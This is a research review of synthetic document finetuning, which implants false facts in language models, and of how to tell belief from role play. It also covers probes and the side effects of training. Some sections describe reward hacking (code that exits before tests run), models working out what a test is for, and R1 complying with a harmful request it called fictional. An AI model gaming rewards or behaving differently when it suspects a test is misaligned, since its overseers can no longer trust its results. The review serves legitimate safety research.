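In another test, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the false fact over four turns. The fine-tuned models usually kept the fact and often tried to persuade Claude 4 Sonnet of it, citing details from the universe context. In the Kansas debate, Claude 4 Sonnet objected that such a narrow margin could hardly have changed the law immediately. The fine-tuned model replied by citing turnout in rural counties and a legal strategy planned in advance. The prompted model eventually conceded that its account was "indeed problematic", but it never said that the amendment had failed.

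The objection is weak, because a constitutional amendment in Kansas needs only a simple majority. The second model also never stated the real result in the printed exchange with the fine-tuned model. A debate like this measures how readily a model concedes as well as what it has learned, so a model with shallow knowledge could do well if it rarely concedes.

Several other kinds of pressure had little effect on the fine-tuned models:

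- Surrounding the question with up to ten distracting clauses did not reduce belief.
- When researchers pointed out outside facts that contradicted the false one, the models often replied that the matter required "a nuanced understanding" and kept both.
- Where a wrong answer would cause real harm, the fine-tuned models kept subtle falsehoods and false events from before the cutoff much more often than a model told to pretend.

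The result with distracting clauses is encouraging for a scenario test, because a realistic brief for a magazine article contains plenty of unrelated instructions.

Search results had a much stronger effect. When Slocum and colleagues gave the fine-tuned models a simulated web search that returned the true universe context, belief in the false facts fell substantially. But when the search returned the false universe context, the unmodified model adopted the false account about as often, for most types of fact, as the fine-tuned models returned to the true one. So the drop shows that models defer to search results, not that the injected belief was especially fragile. The same text had the least effect in the system prompt and the most when it appeared to come from the web.

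A scenario test should therefore run with web search off. If the model can look up LIV's first season, a review that names Johnson as champion shows only what the search returned.

### Thinking for longer

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether longer reasoning weakens an injected belief, using Qwen3-32B and six of the facts: two egregious, two subtle and two from before the cutoff. They lengthened the reasoning in four ways:

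- asking for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps of thought
- asking for increasingly rigorous analysis
- asking the model to think as if it had anything from five seconds to a full working day
- enforcing an exact number of reasoning tokens, by cutting long reasoning short and preventing short reasoning from ending

None of the prompts consistently reduced belief in the implanted facts, even though they told the model to look for contradictions and question its own knowledge. The model switched between the true and false claims during its reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. When it did, it usually moved towards the truth on egregious facts and towards the falsehood on more plausible ones.

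The reasoning stopped at about 1,200 tokens because the model began to repeat itself. Current reasoning models can work productively for far longer, so the result is weak evidence about them. Slocum and colleagues also suggest that training for reasoning had never rewarded models for questioning what they firmly believe, and that later training might do so.

Once the model used one version of the event early in its reasoning, it rarely switched. If the same is true of long scenarios, the first sentence that depends on the event may determine which version the rest follows, which is another reason to use many different prompts.

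Slocum and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a public description of synthetic document finetuning (SDF), then used SDF to inject a false fact. The fact took hold as well as it did without that training.

### The model that used a law and then rejected it

In the critique test, a model first answers a question in line with the false fact. The researchers then tell it that the answer came from a different model with some false beliefs, and ask it to identify exactly what is false and answer the question again. In the Kansas case, the fine-tuned model failed to identify the mistake. Its response raised the question of whether the six-week abortion ban was still blocked, then repeated that the amendment had passed.

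In the critique, the model trained on inverse-cube gravity did find the false law, although it had used that law to solve physics problems. Other egregious facts also did much worse in the critique than in ordinary questions, while more plausible ones did about as well in both. Telling the model that a different model had written the text was sometimes more effective than telling it the text was its own.

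The model may not have known the truth all along, even though it identified the false law in the critique. When solving a physics problem, it has to calculate a force and has no reason to doubt the formula. In the critique, it is told that something is wrong and asked for the most likely error, so a small doubt about the law is enough for the model to single it out.

A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a passage contains exactly one false statement, and let qᵢ be the probability the model gave to statement i being false before it heard this. If the doubts are independent, the updated probability that statement i is the false one is

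P(i is the false one) = [qᵢ ÷ (1 − qᵢ)] ÷ Σⱼ [qⱼ ÷ (1 − qⱼ)]

Suppose the model is 80% sure of the inverse-cube law and 99% sure of each of ten other statements in the passage. The law's odds of being false are 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, and the odds for the other ten add up to about 0.10. If exactly one statement is wrong, the probability that it is the law is 0.25 ÷ 0.35, or about 71%. A consistent reasoner could therefore use the law in its homework and then name it as the error.

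A language model may not reason consistently. The two requests may lead it to different material, with the physics problem drawing on the synthetic documents and the critique on years of textbooks and corrected exams. Researchers could help tell these explanations apart by asking the model whether the passage contains any mistake, without saying that it does. If the model still rejects the law, its doubt is more than a response to the hint. They could also run the original critique on entirely true passages to see how often the model calls a fact from its original training a mistake.

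*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that how much a belief varies with context probably depends mostly on what the belief is about, not on how the model acquired it. If so, gravity is an especially bad case, because the inverse-square law appears in school physics, spaceflight, astronomy and popular science, and any of these can lead the model back to it. The outcome of one referendum and one golfer's choice of tour appear in a narrower range of texts. Belief in Johnson's refusal should therefore be less likely to vary with context than belief in the gravity law, although Johnson is famous enough that a researcher should check.

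Most scenario prompts resemble the physics problem, because they ask for a piece of writing and give no hint of an error. A model could write many reviews that follow the false history and still list Johnson's refusal as a mistake when asked to check one.

Some scenarios include someone who questions claims, such as a fact-checker annotating a magazine profile of Johnson, an editor writing a newspaper's corrections column, or two radio commentators arguing about who left for LIV. To write the sceptic's lines, the model has to consider what could be wrong with the false account, and it may recall the real one. A test should include some sceptical scenarios and report their results separately. If the model follows the false history in 95% of outputs from 15 ordinary prompts but only 35% of outputs from five sceptical ones, the 80% average hides the difference.

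### Looking for belief in the activations

Slocum and colleagues also tried to read the model's beliefs from its activations, using linear probes. A probe takes the activation vector h at the last token of a statement and computes

P(true) = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−(w · h + b))]

The weights w and the constant b come from training on 200 answers known to be true or false. Each answers a simple question about which category something belongs to, such as whether a Colombian airline is a company or a plant. The vectors came from layer 35 of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

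They then applied the probe to the injected facts and counted a fact as believed only if the probe classified the false statement as true and the real one as false. Both prompting and SDF met this test for most facts, and the main exceptions were the most egregious falsehoods.

This probe therefore can't distinguish a model that has absorbed a fact from one that has only read it in its prompt. A prompted model passes the probe but abandons the fact a few turns into a debate. Repeating the measurement with the warning about false training separated the two kinds of model better, because the warning weakened the signs of belief more in prompted models than in fine-tuned ones.

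The probe also worked less well on statements written as conversation, where it often classified the false facts as true even in the unmodified model. A sentence in the middle of a story differs even more from the questions the probe was trained on. Researchers should check that a probe can separate ordinary true and false sentences in fiction before using it on generated scenarios.

### A probe trained to catch injected facts

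Slocum and colleagues ran a stricter test, looking for any direction in the activations that separates injected falsehoods from real knowledge. They injected 20 false and 20 true facts into a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 more subjects about which they had injected nothing. They trained each probe on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. To succeed, a probe had to classify a new injected falsehood as false without also classifying true facts as false.

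The probes detected most of the injected falsehoods but missed all five events from after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five from before it. No linear probe of this kind could distinguish those eight from real knowledge. When the researchers left the 20 injected true facts out of the training, the probes could also use traces of synthetic documents in general. They then detected more of the events from before the cutoff, though two of the five still partly escaped detection.

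Catching a fact doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because the probe may be detecting something else about it. To find out what, Slocum and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large set:

h ≈ Σ aᵢdᵢ

Many of the directions dᵢ respond to a recognisable kind of text, and researchers call these *features*. The team built a probe by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones, then measured how closely its direction matched each feature. They examined the 20 strongest matches, which included these:

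| What the feature responds to | Match with "true" |
|---|---|
| Wrong geography and history, such as Toronto being Canada's capital | −0.36 |
| Conspiracy theories and other unsupported claims | −0.29 |
| Hypothetical physics, such as a baseball thrown at 90% of the speed of light | −0.26 |
| Cautious or traditional choices | +0.31 |
| Labels such as "true" and "false" | +0.33 |
| Things that are statistically normal or typical of a majority | +0.34 |

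One would expect a probe for falsehood to use the features for wrong geography and conspiracy theories. The features for normal and traditional things probably appear because the documents so often describe the injected fact as surprising. A probe can use that tone to detect the fact even if the model fully accepts it.

The feature for hypothetical physics matters most for altered history because it suggests that the model may represent some injected facts partly as suppositions. A researcher could record this feature while the fine-tuned model writes its season review, and again while it writes about a season it learned from real reports. If the feature is much more active in the first case, the model may be treating the false season as hypothetical. But the analysis pooled 20 false facts, including absurd ones, so it doesn't show that Johnson's story activates the feature at all.

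### Passing every test and failing later

What a model learns in later training can also show how deeply it holds a belief. Jose and Stastny (*Shallow Beliefs*, 2026) tested this with *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. For example, a model asked to write a program may write one that quits before any tests run. Models that learn to do this often start to behave badly in unrelated situations too. Telling the model in its training prompts that the hacks are acceptable can prevent the wider bad behaviour, and Jose and Stastny wanted to know whether an injected belief could do the same.

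Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents, roughly 200 million tokens, that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. That is ten times as much text as Slocum and colleagues used for each fact. On tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues' evaluation, including the practical tasks, the critique and the debate, the trained model expressed the belief far more often than the original model did. It also judged its own hacks more favourably.

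Next, both models learned to hack, and the fine-tuned model then behaved worse than the model without the documents. On an average of ten measures of misconduct, its training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model. It should have behaved better if the new belief had replaced the old association between hacking and bad conduct. The prompt still worked on the original model, bringing its scores close to those of models that never learned to hack.

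In a second experiment, about 19,000 documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, a link the original model didn't make. This time, as intended, the model cited consequences to justify its ethical judgements much more often after it learned to hack. Neither the documents nor learning to hack had this effect alone.

Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF can add an association that guides later learning but, with this amount of training, can't override one that already exists. They used one model, one set of coding problems and four or five runs per condition. A link between cheating and bad character is also probably much harder to replace than a sports result, and the documents made the model behave worse on one measure before it had learned any hacks. Still, the model had convincingly appeared to hold the belief in behavioural tests, and those results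 did not predict what happened next.

The Johnson story has to override an existing fact, so a similar test would be worthwhile. A researcher could train the fine-tuned model to write coldly about golfers who joined LIV and warmly about those who stayed, leaving Johnson out of the examples. If the model then writes a cold profile of Johnson, it still groups him with the players who left, regardless of how it answers questions about June 2022. The researcher should also give the unmodified model the same training, to confirm that the habit extends to players left out of the examples.

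### The experiment that is still missing

A limited search, which did not cover multi-agent simulations, found no study in which researchers fine-tuned a model on a false historical event and then had it write open-ended narratives. Several studies come close in one respect. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) has models write news articles, policy briefs and debate arguments about disputed events, but the prompts that ask for a revised history explicitly tell the model to adopt it, and every model tested then changed its account sharply. Lee and colleagues propose whole sets of invented news reports as training material for forecasting. Wilkens outlines almost the full experiment for literary history but leaves it to future work. A scholar would add knowledge to a model or withhold it, generate new texts and compare them with existing ones.

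*Do LLMs Rewrite History?* points out that a text can distort an event without stating anything plainly false, for example by calling a genocide "population displacement during conflict". A generated story about a Kansas clinic could be similarly vague, referring only to "the new legal situation". That phrase would fit both the true and the false history, but the model might have chosen it because it had learned two conflicting versions. Scoring such phrases separately from stories that don't mention the event at all would show whether the injection made the phrases more common.

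Invented names can help in scoring vague stories. The injected account calls the Kansas amendment "Value the Unborn", while the real one was called "Value Them Both". A story that uses the invented name has drawn on the synthetic documents, even if it never gives the result of the vote. It makes sense to include a few such names in a universe context, as long as the scorer doesn't treat a name alone as proof that the story follows the false history.

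The closest thing to a direct test is a small example in Slocum and colleagues' work on models that bring up an injected fact too often. A user writing a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson asks how to make committee votes emotionally moving. The model, which was fine-tuned on a false account of the drug Relyvrio succeeding, offers a sample passage in which a Dr. Rodriguez, whose sister died of ALS, reads results showing a 37% reduction in functional decline. The user never mentioned the drug, and the 37% figure comes from the false account.

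The scenario in this passage follows the injected fact. But Slocum and colleagues were looking for unwanted mentions, so they scored each answer only on whether it mentioned the drug or the vote. A passage in which the trial failed would have counted the same. The passage may therefore be better evidence of how prominent the drug had become in the model than of how well the model had absorbed the false result.

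Their practical tasks come closest among the tests that score which account an answer fits. These tasks ask for realistic work without stating the false fact, and the judge ignores details that the model could have picked up from the request. But they don't test anything that depends on length and on several consequences at once. A plan for a trading program needs one theory, while a history of LIV's first two seasons needs a different captain, champion and list of suspended players, all consistent with one another from the first page to the last. None of the tests shows whether a model can stay consistent for that long or would slip back into the real history, for example by bringing Johnson back as defending champion in the final chapter.

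In a simulation with several characters, each character's lines would become part of the prompt for the others. If one character remarks that Johnson won the title in Bangkok, the rest may accept it, just as models deferred to search results. Because a single reversion could spread through the whole conversation this way, reversions should be counted per simulation rather than per line of dialogue.

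The characters may also work out what the researcher is testing. Wilkens cites a 2025 study by Zhou and colleagues in which GPT-4o and Qwen3 inferred the purpose of a social simulation in 53% of the cases examined. When the researchers enforced stricter design rules, including one that agents should not be able to guess the hypothesis, many effects reported in earlier simulations did not appear. A model that recognises that the altered history is being tested could follow it perfectly for that reason alone.

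## Telling belief from role play

Suppose a model fine-tuned on the Johnson story writes 100 previews of LIV's 2023 season, and none calls him the defending champion. The previews can't show whether the model now treats his refusal as a fact or is role-playing, which means acting as if the refusal were true because the context, or its recent training, seems to call for that.

### An instruction to pretend

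An informal replication of Wang and colleagues' experiments shows how serious this problem is. A researcher had Claude 4 Sonnet write 10,000 documents mentioning the false fact that honey spoils quickly because it contains so much sugar. In reality, the sugar helps preserve honey by drawing water out of bacteria. The researcher then trained Llama 3.3 70B on the documents for three passes.

The researcher then gave the model 50 questions for each of Wang and colleagues' four measures of belief. The fine-tuned model scored between about 48% and 78%, roughly what the original results for egregious falsehoods would predict for that amount of training. The unmodified model scored close to zero on almost everything.

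Next, the researcher tried to get the same scores from the unmodified model with only a prompt:

| What the prompt contained | Result |
|---|---|
| The false fact | Poor on everything except MCQ Knowledge |
| The false fact and ten examples based on common misconceptions, such as glass being a slow-flowing liquid | Much better on open-ended questions, little better on MCQ Distinguish |
| The false fact and ten examples based on obvious falsehoods, such as the Pacific being smaller than Lake Superior | Better than the fine-tuned model on all four measures |
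| An instruction to pretend that the false fact is true | 100% on all four measures |

Each example contained a false fact, a question, and an answer that went along with the fact. Obvious falsehoods probably worked better than misconceptions because they made it clearer that the model should play along. The last prompt told the model to play along, and scores with that prompt stayed at or near 100% even when the researcher added a warning that the model had just been trained on something false, or supplied the true fact.

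### Why the perfect score is a problem

A model instructed to pretend is told that the fact is false, so nobody would conclude that it believes the fact. Every point it scores is therefore a false positive. If a pretending model always passes the test, a pass by the fine-tuned model isn't evidence that it believes the fact rather than pretending in this way.

One could object that the comparison is unfair. Adding hormones to a urine sample will fool a pregnancy test, but the test still works in normal use, and the fine-tuned model likewise answers plain questions with no instruction to pretend. The researcher accepts this argument for beliefs a model already has, but not for developing ways to inject new ones, because choosing the method that scores highest may favor one that teaches the model to play along. That would be like using pregnancy tests to compare fertility treatments when some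 of the treatments contain the hormone the test detects.

There are reasons to doubt that synthetic document finetuning (SDF) works by teaching a model to role-play. The training documents look like web pages and contain no instruction to pretend, yet the assistant states the false fact in its ordinary answers. Slocum and colleagues also found that training on conversations with an instruction to pretend doesn't implant the belief.

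The researchers also had models rate how machine-written the training documents looked. The original Llama model rated the documents on most subjects as highly synthetic. The fine-tuned models rated the documents about their own injected facts as more realistic, and those about the Kansas vote as more realistic than a sample of real web pages. A model that was only pretending would have no obvious reason to change its rating, although familiarity with the documents might also explain the change.

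### Making pretence costly

The researcher who ran the honey experiment proposed testing whether a model still acts on a false fact when doing so conflicts with another goal. Developers train most models to avoid harm, so a model that is only pretending to believe the fact should stop when a user is about to get hurt.

To test this, the researcher chose a second false fact, which made something dangerous sound beneficial, and trained Llama on it in the same way. The test questions came from simulated users who clearly intended to act on the false fact. The fine-tuned model should have stuck to the false fact while the prompted models abandoned it. Instead, every model scored low, and the model told to pretend scored highest, at 20%.

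The researcher considered three explanations. The test might be impossible to pass, but this seemed unlikely because Llama readily recommends safe products of the same kind. SDF might not create real beliefs. The third explanation, which the researcher thought most likely, was that the training was too short. It made three passes through 10,000 documents, less than a fifth of the amount that had worked best in the original experiments, which was four passes through 40,000.

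A commenter suggested that the documents were at fault, since the fine-tuned model had also done badly on open-ended questions and Generative Distinguish. The model that wrote the documents may have avoided promoting a harmful claim by never stating it clearly or by contradicting it later. The commenter recommended filtering the documents or choosing a fact that is harmless by itself and dangerous only in combination with a particular request. For example, a false claim about how much weight a material can bear would do no harm in an encyclopedia article but could injure someone about to stand on a shelf.

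If the model never learned the fact properly, the low scores show little about whether harm avoidance is a good measure of belief. Slocum and colleagues' later result was more encouraging. Their fine-tuned models kept plausible false facts in harmful situations much more often than a model told to pretend did.

Even with good documents, the measure can fail in both directions. A model may believe the fact and still refuse because the subject resembles others it has learned to avoid, or it may keep pretending despite the harm. The same researcher later saw DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 comply with a harmful request in a staged scenario while its written reasoning described the setting as fictional.

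Johnson's choice of tour can't injure anyone, but a researcher could make the pretence conflict with honesty instead. If the user asks for a season summary and explains that a newspaper will print it as a correction, or that it will settle a bet, a model that is only playing along has a reason to stop.

### Actors who take back their lines

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied models that were definitely role-playing. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin. For each character, they collected claims that people believed at the time but that are now known to be false, such as that an invisible "aether" carries light waves.

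The researchers trained one version of the model on 300 questions answered in character. They inserted a false claim as the model's own answer, then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The model defended the claim only 14% of the time, often taking it back while still speaking as the character. It defended claims that were true both in the character's time and today 65% of the time. The 65% figure is a useful baseline, because a model that gives up about a third of its true claims under mild pressure can't be expected to defend every injected one.

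The honey model, by contrast, kept pretending when warned, probably because its instruction covered every answer, whereas a prompt to play Darwin assigns a role without listing the claims to defend. Resistance to a challenge is therefore good evidence that a model isn't playing a loosely defined role, but it does little to rule out a strict instruction.

More intensive character training made the difference less clear. Sturgeon and colleagues distilled a written account of each character's worldview into the model, then trained it on self-descriptions in that character's voice. This version defended 62% of the false claims. Their comparison model, which had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice, defended 56% of the false claims in its own test.

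Linear probes gave a different ranking. On a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones, scores for the false claims rose by 0.05 after the simple character training, 0.12 after the intensive version and 0.28 in the misaligned model. So two models can defend false claims about equally often but differ considerably in how they represent them. The two tests used different claims, so the comparison is rough.

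### What belief should mean

Whether these models believe anything depends on the definition of belief. Sutradhar and Roger, like Slocum and colleagues, define it mainly by how a model behaves. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) quotes a simpler definition from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, under which a model believes something if it consistently says so when asked directly. The model pretending that honey spoils counts as believing it under this definition.

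Daniel Dennett also defined belief broadly, as a state that carries information, separate from any desire, so that even a thermostat has one. He thought we are justified in saying that a raccoon has beliefs because this helps us predict what it will do. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues adopt this view in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) but add conditions from later philosophers, including sensitivity to new information and some logical consistency. A model that accepts that vipers are vertebrates should also accept that they have brains, and should give the same answer when the question is reworded. The researchers tested small models, with about 100 million weights, and found them consistent across rewordings less than 70% of the time.

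Smolin and Wilder (2026) found in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* that it is useful to describe highly capable models as holding beliefs, and that inferred beliefs generally predict outputs better in more capable models.

Dennett's approach can still distinguish belief from pretence, because they lead to different behaviour. A model that believes Johnson stayed should rely on that whenever it is relevant, whereas a model that is pretending should stop when the role play ends or when pretending puts it at a disadvantage.

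*Are language models rational?* (2024) offers another way to tell belief from role play. It argues that belief differs from other ways of representing the world because a belief is correct only if it is true. There is nothing wrong with a false pretence, so a pretender can ignore good evidence that should change a believer's mind.

A model that sticks to a false claim may be role-playing, although stubbornness is usually read as a sign of deep belief. The honey model kept to its false account even with the true fact in its prompt, which suggests pretence. Slocum and colleagues' fine-tuned models often returned to the truth when a simulated web search supplied it, as we would expect if they had believed the false claim. The most convincing sign of belief would be a model that keeps its claim under pressure that adds no evidence, such as "are you sure?", but drops it when a reliable source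 contradicts it.

### Looking for a belief inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in a language model. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a model can't receive the winnings and may not want them. Researchers do, however, have complete access to its activations. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal marker of truth and give four requirements for calling it belief-like:

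- *Accuracy*: it marks true statements as true on subjects the model should know about.
- *Coherence*: it gives consistent results for rewordings, negations and combinations of statements.
- *Uniformity*: it works in the same way across different subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on it to decide what to write.

Any one of these requirements can be met without the others. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that were more than 80% accurate on ordinary factual statements. When they added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently learned something that coincided with truth only in the original sentences.

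The use requirement can be tested on generated scenarios. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine shifting a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model then recommends a newspaper for a walk in the rain, it was relying on that representation. A researcher could likewise shift "Johnson stayed with the PGA Tour" towards false and regenerate the season preview. If Johnson is the defending champion in the new version, the original preview probably depended on the model treating that claim as true. If nothing changes, the model may have been going along with the story out of habit, or the researcher may have altered something other than the intended representation.

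This approach is hard to apply to an injected fact, because researchers have to calibrate the marker on claims that are settled as true and then rely on it for a false one. In recent history, the true claims are also mostly the widely reported ones, and the synthetic documents report Johnson's refusal thousands of times.

### Whose belief is it?

All of this assumes that the model has a single set of beliefs. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) discusses the alternative that a model trained on text by millions of authors simulates whichever author fits the context. In that case, only the simulated author has beliefs, so it is unclear whose belief an edit changes. Later training rewards truthfulness and consistency, which may give models beliefs of their own, but nobody knows to what extent.

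Belief is harder to tell from role play in a generated scenario because the scenario has a narrator. A preview in a fan magazine may follow the false history because the model has attributed that belief to the magazine's writer. A researcher can check by asking the model to describe the same event as several narrators, such as an encyclopedia editor, an accountant at LIV and a rival golfer. If only the fan magazine version follows the injected fact, the model may be attributing the fact to a character rather than believing it.

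According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, a prompt that gives a model a false identity normally appears to change what the model believes about itself. The model left the role only when given convincing contrary evidence or prompts close to a jailbreak.

### Three signs in a generated scenario

**Unprompted use.** A model that believes a fact should use it even when nothing in the request hints at it, but answers to direct questions don't reliably predict whether it will. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false documents and compared them with models trained on matching true ones. The models trained on false documents gave the false answer to direct questions at least 95.8% of the time. But in a game where the models' factual answers fed into a choice of card, training on the false documents raised the share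 of choices matching the falsehood by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

A gap like this doesn't prove that the models were pretending, since they may have learned the fact too shallowly for it to affect their decisions. A model's use of an injected fact without being asked about it is better evidence of belief when the fact isn't in the prompt, because a model instructed to pretend the fact is true will also use it without being asked.

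Leaving out phrases such as "in this scenario" is only weak evidence of belief, because a model playing a role well would leave them out too. Sutradhar and Roger's models also invented supporting authorities for a false fact and dismissed the true one as outdated, but a role-playing model could do the same. Their models acted on false facts more often when the facts were in a narrative style. This might be because stories are more convincing or because they encourage role play, so a researcher should also test a plain version of the false history.

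Once the model has written the preview, the researcher can test whether the belief persists outside the fiction by asking the model to set aside any fiction and say which details on a list are real. The list should include Johnson's refusal, some true events from the 2022 season and a quotation that the model made up for the article. A model that has absorbed the false history should mark the refusal as real and the quotation as invented. If it marks everything as real, it is still role-playing, and its answer doesn't show whether it believes the refusal happened.

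The pretending model used for comparison needs an instruction that covers only the article. Otherwise it will probably go on pretending, as the honey model did.

These signs differ in strength, as some invented probabilities show:

| Observation | If the model believes | If it is pretending | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the refusal unprompted | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.1 |
| Doesn't mention a source | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.4 |
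| Calls the refusal real after leaving the fiction | 0.85 | 0.20 | 4.3 |

If the observations are independent under each explanation, the ratios multiply to about 6.5. Someone who began with even odds would then be about 87% sure that the model believed the story. Most of the combined ratio comes from the last observation. If the model is following a strict instruction to keep pretending whatever anyone asks, the 0.20 becomes 1 and the combined ratio falls to about 1.3.

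## What else changes when a false fact is trained in

Fine-tuning a model on a false fact changes weights that also store much of its other knowledge, so it can disturb true facts, as weight edits do. This damage can be mistaken for absorption of the false fact. If a fine-tuned model stops naming Dustin Johnson as LIV's first champion, it may have absorbed the false claim that he never joined, or it may have become unreliable about golf results in general.

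### Facts that should not move

Control facts help to separate these explanations. The false history gives no reason for them to change. One example is who won the Masters in April 2022, two months before the real and false histories diverge. Here are some invented results:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Season previews that name Johnson as defending champion | 90% | 20% |
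| Articles that name the right Masters winner | 95% | 60% |

If training had damaged the model's knowledge of Johnson's title only as much as its knowledge of the Masters result, the model would still name him in about 57% of previews (90 × 60 ÷ 95). General damage could therefore explain 33 points of the 70-point fall, leaving 37 points to be explained by the injected fact.

This estimate assumes that training disturbs both facts equally, so one control isn't enough. A dozen would be better, some about golf and some about unrelated subjects. If the model's answers get worse only on the golf controls, the training has harmed its knowledge of golf. The model trained on neutral documents should be tested on the same controls, to show whether the false content caused the harm or any fine-tuning would have.

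### A small model and a larger one

One researcher used control statements in an informal experiment on the 3-billion-weight and 8-billion-weight versions of Llama 3, training separate copies on three of Wang and colleagues' egregious falsehoods: bad advice on baking cakes, the discovery of a dwarf planet in 2024, and sums whose answers depend on where you are.

For each falsehood, the researcher had a language model write 20 consequences, their 20 negations and 20 unrelated controls, then checked the statements by hand. A consequence B of the injected fact R had to satisfy

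P(B) < P(B | R) < 1

so R makes B more likely but not certain. A new planet, for example, makes it more likely that schools updated their science curricula in 2025. It has no bearing on whether sloths can hold their breath longer than dolphins.

The researcher read the models' ratings from their activations with a linear probe built, like Wang and colleagues', from correct and incorrect translations. Training changed the ratings as follows:

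| Injected fact | Model | The fact itself | Its consequences | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes | 3B | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| Cakes | 8B | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Planet | 3B | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Planet | 8B | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Mathematics | 3B | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| Mathematics | 8B | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

After training, the 3B model rated the consequences of all three false facts as more likely, but its ratings of the unrelated controls changed too. Some of the apparent reasoning from the false facts may therefore be spillover. The 8B model's ratings of the controls stayed largely stable, but it rated the consequences as more likely only for the mathematics fact. The planet fact is a weak test because both models already rated the planet's discovery as likely before training.

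Either pattern would spoil an altered history. A model like the 3B one might remove Johnson from LIV but also get the Masters wrong. A model like the 8B one might learn that he stayed with the PGA Tour but still describe him as captain of the 4Aces. The experiment used only two small models and 20 statements per group, so it can't show whether larger models generally behave like the 8B one.

Training changed the models' ratings of related statements even when the models had been confident about them beforehand. Ratings rose most for consequences the models had rated very unlikely, and fell most for negations they had rated very likely. Some of this is unavoidable, since a rating near zero has little room to fall, but the unrelated controls didn't show this pattern.

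### Less certain about everything

The researcher also tested 40 plain statements, such as that the Great Wall of China is in China or that Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*. These are the 8B model's average ratings:

| Training text | True statements | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| False advice on cakes | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| False planet | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| False mathematics | 0.70 | 0.03 |
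| Neutral dialogues about air travel | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| Truthful assistant conversations | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Genuine mathematical reasoning | 0.80 | 0.05 |

After the 8B model was trained on falsehoods, the probe scored true statements as less true. In the 3B model, scores for true statements barely changed, but the average score for false ones rose from 0.08 to between 0.14 and 0.18. The effect remained when a new probe was fitted after training, so a mismatch between the old probe and the trained model doesn't fully explain it.

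The researcher concluded that training on false facts in particular makes a model distinguish less clearly between true and false. The last row of the table makes this less certain, because training on genuine mathematical reasoning narrowed the gap between true and false statements by 0.13, almost as much as training on falsehoods did on average (0.15). None of the comparison texts were synthetic documents, so the style of synthetic documents could also be partly responsible. Training on synthetic documents about true facts, as Slocum and colleagues did for their probes, would be a better comparison.

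### Believing in Harry Potter

A model can also lose track of which people, places and companies exist. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, call this *reality drift*. They asked models whether a named thing was real or fictional, supplied the first words of the answer, "It is", and compared the probabilities of the two possible next words:

P(real) = P("real") ÷ [P("real") + P("fictional")]

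Most of their models had learned an unusual habit, such as promoting animal welfare, from synthetic documents that had nothing to do with the names in the test. Training raised Qwen3-14B's estimate of the chance that Harry Potter was real from 1% to 55%. For the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, the estimate rose from 3% to 53%. The gap between its estimates for real names and for ones the researchers had made up, such as Orrenhaus Labs, shrank from 87 percentage points to 31. In Llama 3.3 70B, the gap shrank from 78 to 23.

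Putting a masked tag in front of each document, as Slocum and colleagues did, cut the rating of made-up names from 59% to 28%, still well above the unmodified model's 6%. The tag also weakened the habit the documents were meant to teach.

Nutter and colleagues then trained Qwen3-14B on five false facts, including that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015 and killed 3,430 people. They compared ordinary SDF with a method of their own called *grafting*. A chat model starts as a base model that only continues text, and developers then train it to follow instructions. Grafting trains the false fact into the base model and adds the resulting weight change to the finished chat model:

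θ_grafted = θ_chat + (θ_base after SDF − θ_base)

The synthetic documents therefore never alter the chat model directly, which Nutter and colleagues suspect is where the damage comes from.

| | Unmodified | Ordinary SDF | Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the injected facts | 9.8% | 92.8% | 81.8% |
| P(real) for made-up names | 5.6% | 18.5% | 9.1% |
| Gap between real and made-up names, in points | 87.3 | 67.4 | 80.5 |
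| Score on graduate-level science questions | 62.1% | 29.7% | 57.9% |

Reality drift was milder than with the unusual habits, perhaps because half the training examples were ordinary web pages and instructions, and it went in both directions. Under ordinary SDF, the rating of real names fell from about 93% to 86% (the second and third rows added together). The drop in science scores also matters for scenarios, because a model that has lost that much ability may write a confused season review for reasons unrelated to Johnson.

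Stopping early didn't prevent the drift. The model trained with ordinary SDF reached the grafted model's level of belief in open-ended answers between a quarter and three-eighths of the way through training. By then, the gap between real and made-up names had already fallen to 60.3 points, which was smaller than at the end of training.

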